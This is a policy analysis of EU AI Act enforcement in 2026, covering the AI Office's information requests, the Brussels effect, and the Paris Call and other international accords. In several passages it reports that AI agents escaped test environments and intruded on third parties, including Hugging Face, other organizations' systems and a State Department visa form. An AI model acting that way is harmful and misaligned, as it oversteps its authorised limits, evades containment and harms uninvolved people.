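The European Commission gained enforcement powers over frontier developers on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after a letter from the US Commerce Department shut off two Anthropic models. The Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer. By early December the office had publicly used only its power to demand information. It sent developers questions about safety in August, and it sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic in November because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

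### What the Commission can do

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model when the documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it tell the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

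The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could therefore owe up to $1.2 billion, and the €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer up to this maximum for breaking a safety duty, refusing to answer questions, misleading it or blocking an evaluation. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a first offense would probably be much lower than the maximum.

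Losing the European market could cost more than the fine. If the same developer made 15% of its sales in the EU, withdrawing completely would cost it $6 billion a year in revenue. An order against one new model would cost less, because some customers would keep using older models.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission evaluates models. The Commission can order access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and they can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees. If necessary, the developer must switch off any logging that would let it trace what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could learn which tests the Commission runs and train its next model to pass them.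 AISI has sometimes had this much access, but only with the developer's agreement.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it checks their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people who know frontier models best have recently tested them for their developers, so the check could reduce the already small number of experts available.

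The Commission's fastest power is an interim measure. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. This is the closest any ally has come to the power Washington used in June. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, if asked, give it access to the file. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine, which the developer can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

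Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Developers still don't need approval to release a model, so the AI Office would have to know about it and act in time. The office will often know, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the computing threshold. It is unclear whether the office's roughly 40 safety staff could examine the model before launch.

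### Older models and the Omnibus

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring into compliance any models they placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025. The delay matters less each month as companies retire these models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so the AI Office can now enforce the duties for GPT-5 and its successors.

The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the amendments' entry into force to July 27, six days before enforcement began. The main delay concerns "high-risk" systems, a category defined by use, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Their providers now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to comply. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the deadline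 moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Companies already selling generative AI got four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to put machine-readable marks on its output.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to fine their developers. It also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, and that day the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The developer in the illustration could therefore owe more than twice as much for an image generator that breaks the ban as for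 a model that helps someone build a pathogen.

The Omnibus postponed rules that also weigh on European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, but did not postpone the rules that fall mainly on a few American developers. The delays therefore do not look like a concession to American officials, who had long wanted lighter European rules. According to the recitals, the rules were postponed because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

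### Two rounds of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The request was titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

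Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to August 29. In one set, the Commission asked developers about security, independent external testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said they were developers of the most advanced models around the world. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

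The safety questions followed incidents in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organizations. On July 31, two days before the AI Office's powers began, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. One request concerned whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

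On October 9 the European Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it on enforcement. The Commission lists the subjects as loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel can formally warn the AI Office of a systemic risk, and such a warning gives the Commission grounds to evaluate a model. Its members include Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, who had all helped write the Code's safety chapter.

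The second round went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, on November 6. Virkkunen revealed it to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon three days later. She said that companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and sometimes learned of cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

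The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) writes in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (Diário de Notícias) that every company had answered the August questions and that her staff were still analyzing the replies.

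In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies. That was true in the everyday sense, but in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step. One clear result by then was that American companies had answered a foreign regulator's questions about security inside their own laboratories, which no British minister could have required.

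Large EU cases often take years, but three months of questions is slow by the standards of frontier AI, and several groups want the Commission to move faster. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety center, published an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked EU leaders to support every later step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, if the answers proved inadequate.

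### Bradford's five conditions

An EU requirement protects people outside Europe only if companies apply it there too. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and identified five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict rules, regulatory targets that cannot move beyond the regulator's reach, and products that are costly to make in separate versions for each region.

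Frontier models meet the first condition fairly well. The EU has about 450 million mostly affluent consumers, and a developer that left would lose their business to competitors. However, large developers rarely publish the EU's share of their revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate how much leaving would cost them.

Enforcement capacity is the weakest of the conditions the EU controls. The Commission has more formal power over frontier models than any other allied regulator, but it has little experience examining them and few staff to do it.

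The strictness condition holds because the Act and the Code together hold developers to a higher standard on most points than any other law in force. A developer that satisfies the AI Office will usually meet South Korea's requirements too. If the United States required a license before release, its rule would be stricter, and companies would follow it worldwide regardless of EU rules.

Bradford's fourth condition explains why consumer rules spread more easily than taxes on capital. A bank can move money out of reach of a financial tax, but European customers stay in Europe, so a company has to sell to them there. The Act has this advantage for any model on sale in the EU, but not for one that the developer uses only in its own American offices or provides only to a few American companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

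The last condition is the most interesting for frontier AI because only some safety work is easy to divide by region. Suppose a developer spends $10 million to find out whether a new model helps beginners make biological weapons. The result applies wherever the model is sold, so dividing the market would save nothing. Protecting the weights against theft can't be divided by region either, because a thief needs only one copy.

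Suppose the tests lead the developer to add a filter that also refuses 2% of harmless requests. The developer can run the filter only for European accounts. Some companies would prefer a single setting, because it is simpler or because they would not want to explain to Americans why Europeans were better protected, but separate settings are technically possible. The reports that developers send to the AI Office are even easier to confine to Europe because they are largely confidential. The effect outside Europe should therefore be strongest for testing and security, weaker for safeguards, and weakest for disclosure.

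Earlier studies made mixed predictions. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought a worldwide effect was likely for some rules, especially those on high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies. They also argued that a company is more likely to keep a single product for all markets if compliance requires changes early in development, which would make the testing duties more likely to spread. Anderljung later helped write the Code, which gave him a stake in the prediction.

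Alex Engler, writing for Brookings the same year, expected a more limited effect. He thought the rules would spread through internationally connected platforms and products, but that companies could separate software built for local uses, such as hiring. Frontier models resemble the platforms more than the hiring software, since one model serves customers everywhere. But both studies predate the final form of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so neither is a direct forecast of the Code's effects.

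### What developers have changed

The spread of safety frameworks is the best candidate for an observed effect. By November 2025, Bengio's team counted more than twice as many companies with a framework as a year earlier. The Code may have contributed, given the timing, but the companies had promised frameworks in Seoul before it existed, and California had just made them compulsory for large developers.

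A change in a framework's content would be better evidence of the Code's influence than a count. In September 2025, two months after the Code's publication, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. Manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, but developers had included it less often than biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework that April. Google DeepMind presented the addition as an outgrowth of its research, and it may have been. But Google had signed the Code weeks earlier, and a framework without manipulation would not have met its commitments. The new version applied to Google DeepMind's models generally, so if the Code prompted the change, this was a small Brussels effect.

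It is harder to tell whether the Code has made companies test and protect their models more carefully everywhere, because the relevant evidence is in reports to the AI Office that outsiders cannot read in full. Signing the Code also proves little about how a company behaves in the United States, since it can keep its promises in Europe with measures it had already planned.

Some companies have delayed products in Europe or kept them out:

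- In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They reached European iPhones the following spring.
- In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, and complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment.
- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February.

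These cases show that a company can divide its market when it wants to, which counts against the fifth condition. They provide little evidence about the safety duties, which did not yet apply. Apple was objecting to a competition law, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about using personal data to train models.

The most important delays in 2026 had other causes. The EU waited for Mythos because Anthropic was choosing who could have it, and later because the US government had intervened. No developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from Europe because of the Commission's new powers, though a company that only postponed a launch would not have to explain why. If developers do start to withhold models, the Act will have protected Europeans from some risks but left them without the newest products, while Americans keep using the same models with no added protection.

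EU law can also spread when other governments copy it, which Bradford's followers distinguish from its effect on companies. Schwab and colleagues found little sign of such copying for frontier models in their survey. California's legislators wrote duties similar to the EU's, but they drew mainly on a report by experts their governor had appointed.

### What the EU learns that California does not

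California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The EU therefore adds less to public knowledge than it would have done a year earlier. The two laws differ as follows:

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue over $500 million |
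| **Public disclosure** | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The safety framework, and a report when a model is released |
| **Disclosure to government** | Unredacted framework; a full report on each model with test results and sample outputs | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| **Outside testing** | Required by default, with exceptions | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders |
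| **Incident reports** | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million for each violation |
| **Power to restrict a model** | Yes | No |

California's law is the more useful of the two for journalists and academics because it requires publication. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025, which anyone could then compare with the company's conduct.

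The AI Office learns much more than California's officials do. It can see the test results behind a company's claim that a model is safe, compare them with a competitor's, and ask for whatever is missing. It also hears about a wider range of incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, though deception by a model can count separately if it sharply raises the risk of catastrophe. If an agent quietly broke into a company's servers and the breach was serious, the AI Office would hear about it, but California's officials might not.

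The EU's main addition is that a regulator can act on what it reads. A California official who thinks a developer's reasoning is poor can take the developer to court only if it has broken the law or its own published framework. The maximum European fine for the developer with $40 billion in turnover is also 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. But California has jurisdiction over companies headquartered there, and its law clearly covers models they never sell.

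### Models that stay inside the company

The Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market or puts it into service there. Under its recitals, the duties do not cover a model used purely for internal processes, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A developer in San Francisco could train a powerful model in January, use it internally to write code and run experiments until September, and sell only a weaker successor in Europe. The first model might be more dangerous, especially if it helped design the successor.

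The July incidents raised a related problem because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that this exemption put the tests outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for a poorly secured product, but not for an unreleased agent that attacked a European business from a laboratory in California.

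Defenders of the Act can reasonably counter that the safety duties in Article 55 cover systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the Code requires signatories to assess risks during development. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never meant the test to reach the real world, but that defense would be awkward if its agents had just entered someone else's servers.

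The Commission has acted as though it has jurisdiction. When enforcement began, it listed AI acting outside human control among the risks the rules address (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies must report such incidents. By answering the Commission's questions, the companies let it gather information without first settling whether it has jurisdiction. A fine would probably force a court to decide.

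The Commission's position is strongest for a model already on sale in Europe, because the developer's duties continue while it runs further tests. California's law is better suited to models that have never been released outside the company, where the Commission's position is weakest. The law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries.

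### A small office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, but only a little over 40 worked in its safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after Mythos. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

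At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff, fewer than the 100 that the Code's drafters wanted and fewer than AISI's technical staff. Some will presumably do other work, since the AI Office also enforces rules on deepfake labels, training-data summaries and, under the new division of labor, many AI products that developers build on their own models.

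Virkkunen replied to the Polish member in part that the AI Office could draw on others. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and the Scientific Panel and outside experts can help with evaluations. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to the office, and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. One well-informed employee could save the office months of work. These help, but panel members have other jobs, and an outside expert still needs someone in Brussels who can set the task and judge the result.

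Virkkunen also pointed out that once the powers took effect, companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. A regulator that can compel answers needs fewer investigators, but only to the extent that the answers are reliable. The open letter complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. If a company reports that its model failed a biology test, forty people can read the report in an afternoon, but repeating the test with enough skill and money to draw out everything the model can do might occupy several of them for weeks.

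### The threat of American retaliation

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened to answer European technology rules with trade measures. In February 2025 the president told officials to consider tariffs against governments that fined or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that had digital taxes or similar rules. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including Mistral, which had signed the Code. The same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

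These threats mostly concerned taxes, competition law and online content, not the safety of frontier models. A company facing a large fine under the AI Act would still have a strong incentive to describe the fine as part of the same dispute. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

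The Commission has consistently answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to every company, regardless of origin. The AI Act partly supports this claim, since Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI if its models reach the upper tier. But nearly all the companies at the frontier are American, so even a neutral rule falls mostly on them. In November, Virkkunen also pointed out that several US states were investigating too, which makes it harder to call the Commission's questions an attack on America.

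There is also some evidence that threats do not stop European enforcement. AP reported that the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the last week of July 2026, just before it took up its AI powers, even though earlier antitrust fines on American companies had already annoyed Trump. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Commission has decades of court victories in competition cases but none yet under the AI Act. A court defeat over its first AI fine would therefore do more damage than one in a competition case.

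The questions sent so far are a poor test of Leicht's prediction that Washington would block any demand that placed a serious burden on a developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic could answer them with a few weeks of work by lawyers and engineers. An order to withhold a flagship model from European customers would be a proper test. The US government could respond by barring the developer from serving Europeans at all, as it did for eighteen days in June. The Commission would then have to explain to European businesses why they had also lost the company's other models.

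## The leaders' call, British plans and Washington's partial return, September to December 2026

The AI incidents of July 2026 gave heads of government a reason to deal with frontier AI themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organizations, and AISI's own test agents acted against real people. Alarm over such incidents and warnings from company insiders made AI a major topic at the UN General Assembly in September, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

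Another case became public in October. Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. But it apparently depended on Anthropic to tell it that an AI system had submitted them. Most allied governments depended on developers in the same way. Apart from the EU, they had almost no legal means of making an American company explain an incident.

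### The call of September 21

On September 21, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

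The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the Network's ten members were represented. The other five (France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US) were missing, as were China and India.

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, since only a government can make a test compulsory. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Most of the other 12 would need new laws to require testing. A month earlier, Schwab and colleagues had found that no jurisdiction they surveyed outside the EU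 imposed such a duty, so these governments were asking American developers for testing that they had not required themselves.

The leaders wanted governments to adopt common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Suppose an AI agent that an American company sells in Europe breaks into a hospital's records in Munich and a bank's in Toronto. If the company has signed the EU's code of practice and the breach is serious, it must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. Canadian officials might hear about it only from the bank or the press. With shared reporting, the AI Office would pass on the essentials to Canadian officials, who could warn other banks. Officials would first have to agree on what counts as serious and how to protect the company's confidential information.

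The leaders also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. But Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the statement creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate both. Even if they created the institution, its power would be limited. If a developer trained a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the institution could call a meeting, but the United States could decline to attend.

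The statement is not binding. If Ursula von der Leyen's signature counts for the whole EU, the signatories represented about a quarter of world output and a little over 9% of the world's population. That would meet the economic threshold in ControlAI's proposed treaty but reach less than half the population threshold. These governments had also agreed only to a page of requests, whereas the treaty would commit its members to trade restrictions.

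The call weakens Leicht's criticism that many powerful decision-makers had never heard of the campaign for international red lines. By September, 22 leaders and ministers had signed a text that refers to capability thresholds, and more than 30 had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The call does not weaken his other objection, that the UN cannot act against the will of a major power.

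### What safety organizations contributed

The published statement does not name any safety organization as a drafter or adviser. Its ideas resemble those of safety groups, but they had also appeared in official texts. The Seoul commitments of 2024 used thresholds, and the EU's code requires outside testing by default. Safety groups had helped put these ideas into circulation, and some may have advised the Finnish or Norwegian government, but the resemblance alone does not prove that they did.

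Three weeks later, on October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more specific proposal. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber skills and keep a registry of significant incidents. They wanted developers to start by "air-gapping" frontier models, which means running them on computers with no connection to outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

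Air-gapping would probably have prevented AISI's accident in July, but it would also have made the test less realistic, because the agents could not have downloaded tools as an attacker would. A testing institute would have to copy the tools and websites it needed into a closed network, at some expense.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are poor evidence of existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but that is not an argument against containment standards, which are meant to prevent such failures. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen raised a different doubt, telling Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But it is disputed whether the Act applies to models that a developer is still testing, and several of the incidents happened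 during such testing.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the September statement, brought companies into a similar one on November 9. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists the September statement among the efforts the signatories were building on.

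ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the main commitments. Developers promised to:

- publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- build mechanisms to interrupt a model's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. All the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluations, drawing on the Network's work and covering loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository.

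The repository could be quite useful. In their joint tests of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart used different sets of tasks, and South Korea's institute did not publish most of its results. If several institutes entered their results in one format, an outsider could see where two of them disagreed about a model. But the signatories would still have to settle who decides which results are sensitive, and developers have an interest in defining "sensitive" broadly.

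The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together company commitments for an international response. That gives Paris too much credit, since sixteen companies had made safety commitments in Seoul two years before. The Paris text was new in that companies and governments signed the same document. It sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, the French safety center, objected that nobody could enforce it. Bengio's own safety organization, LawZero, supported it. Both positions are reasonable, because LawZero could value the public commitments even without enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement.

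US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, although his government did not sign. At the Paris summit 21 months earlier, Vance had said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bessent's presence suggests that the administration was now willing to discuss safety with allies, at least when doing so did not commit it to anything.

### Britain as broker

Britain signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the November meeting. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, he instead offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would work toward a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He promised to put the subject at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when leaders of the largest economies will meet in Manchester. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* noted that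 he would have to persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and access and then get the technology companies to agree, which would be harder.

Burnham may have stayed out of the September statement because a broker can lose one side's trust by joining the other side's appeal. He also had practical reasons to avoid a dispute with the White House. That week he said Britain was building a partnership with the United States on AI in defense (Stan 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). AISI had just lost early access to some American models at the White House's request.

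Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the statement and argued that the country should help middle powers coordinate. Britain's absence deprived them of the ally with the most experience of testing frontier models.

The G20 has an advantage over the September coalition because its members include the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, but its leaders normally decide by consensus. Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence" and again dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax". Unless Trump changes his position, Burnham will probably have to choose between a weak text that Trump accepts and a stronger one without the United States.

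British relations with Washington improved on one point. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request that developers not share new models with AISI. Reuters relayed the report in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* and interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change. Britain's closeness to Washington therefore brought results within weeks, but AISI only regained the access it had in the summer, which depended on the consent of developers and the tolerance of the White House.

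The next day Narayan announced plans to strengthen Britain's cyber defenses and to consider how legislation could require companies to report serious AI incidents. Ministers had been promising a broader AI law since 2024, but the government was still only considering options. A reporting duty would legally entitle Britain to information that companies now provide voluntarily. It would be easiest to enforce against companies with British operations, such as Google DeepMind. But ministers would learn of failures only after they had occurred, and the duty would not by itself entitle AISI to examine a model before release.

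Narayan also signed a statement with Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalization minister, on November 12. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments agreed to explore cooperation in six areas, including computing infrastructure and military AI. AISI would share testing methods with its counterpart, AI Norway, and the two would exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. This could help Norway more than Britain, since Norway belongs neither to the Network nor to the panel behind the international safety report. But developers often give AISI information about unreleased models in confidence, and the ministers did not say how much of it AISI could pass on. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

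### The White House accord

By then, the US government had made its own arrangement with developers. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

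Each company agreed to have a dedicated team monitor its models' capabilities through strong internal controls. Outside auditors would check the models' safety, and an independent committee would oversee the internal teams and assess whether the companies had kept to the accord. After company representatives met US officials in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies were to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that they wanted the committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

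The developer in the earlier example allows too small a safety margin in its test for biological weapons. Under the accord, the company's own team might notice, or an auditor that the company pays might object, and the committee could then conclude that the company had broken its promise. Under the EU's code, the company would have to explain the margin to an official at the AI Office, who could demand more evidence and eventually ask the Commission to fine the company or restrict the model. The accord provides no penalty if the company refuses to change anything, but it may still catch some mistakes, because auditors care about their reputations and a company's staff often see problems first.

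Of the three texts signed that autumn, the American one is the only one with dates attached:

| | Leaders' call | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date in 2026** | September 21 | September 29 | November 9 |
| **Governments** | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States | Six countries |
| **Companies** | None | Six, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
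| **Outside checks** | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation requested | Auditors hired by the companies | Access for qualified independent experts |
| **Deadlines** | None | End of 2026 for teams and auditors; January 31, 2027 for the committee | None announced |
| **Penalties** | None | None | None announced |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments in both Washington and Paris. Their agents had caused the July incidents, and both companies were answering questions from the European Commission, so they had the most to gain from showing that they took containment seriously.

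### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to report, until February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". CAISI's list of risks in June 2025 had left out loss of control, so including model control brings the administration closer to what AISI and the EU had been studying all along.

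The task force was firmest about incidents. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate repairs, and told Axios that reporting was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton said on October 17 that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

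Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of how this would work. The government had told Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent this from happening again. He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if nobody told it to. This is a stricter view than Vance had taken in Paris. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and it has not said how it would check that companies report or what would happen to those that don't.

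The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on November 5. It will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, mostly aimed at foreign states, criminal groups and companies that misuse the technology. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance measures, which could eventually affect developers. On legislation, the task force has instructions to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

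### Oversight or self-regulation?

Washington has partly returned to gathering information. Biden's 2023 order required reports before anything went wrong, whereas the new system would concentrate on failures. Officials could therefore learn that an agent had attacked a company without knowing that a more capable agent was in training. Trump's June order on early government access to models partly fills that gap, but developers can decline to take part.

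Washington has made no comparable return on binding rules. The accord can fairly be called "self-regulation", since it leaves each company to design its own controls and Clayton has stressed that the government should not hold developers back.

It describes the relationship between Washington and the developers less accurately. After the Commerce Department shut off two Anthropic models in June, a company that ignored a request from Clayton could reasonably fear a similar letter. This gives American officials an influence that no allied ministry has, but an unpredictable one. A statute sets out what a developer must do and lets a court check whether officials have overstepped, whereas a developer that wants to please the task force has to guess. The administration could also apply this pressure for reasons unrelated to safety.

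Washington's return also did little to include allies in its decisions. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their September summit and agreed that safety measures were necessary, according to iDNES.cz. Axios reported that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A channel between the two countries with the most advanced AI could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding during an incident, and any serious agreement to limit development would have to start there. But the allies are not part of it, so if an American AI agent caused damage in Canada, Beijing might have a clearer way to get an explanation than Ottawa.

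### Did advocates turn back to Washington?

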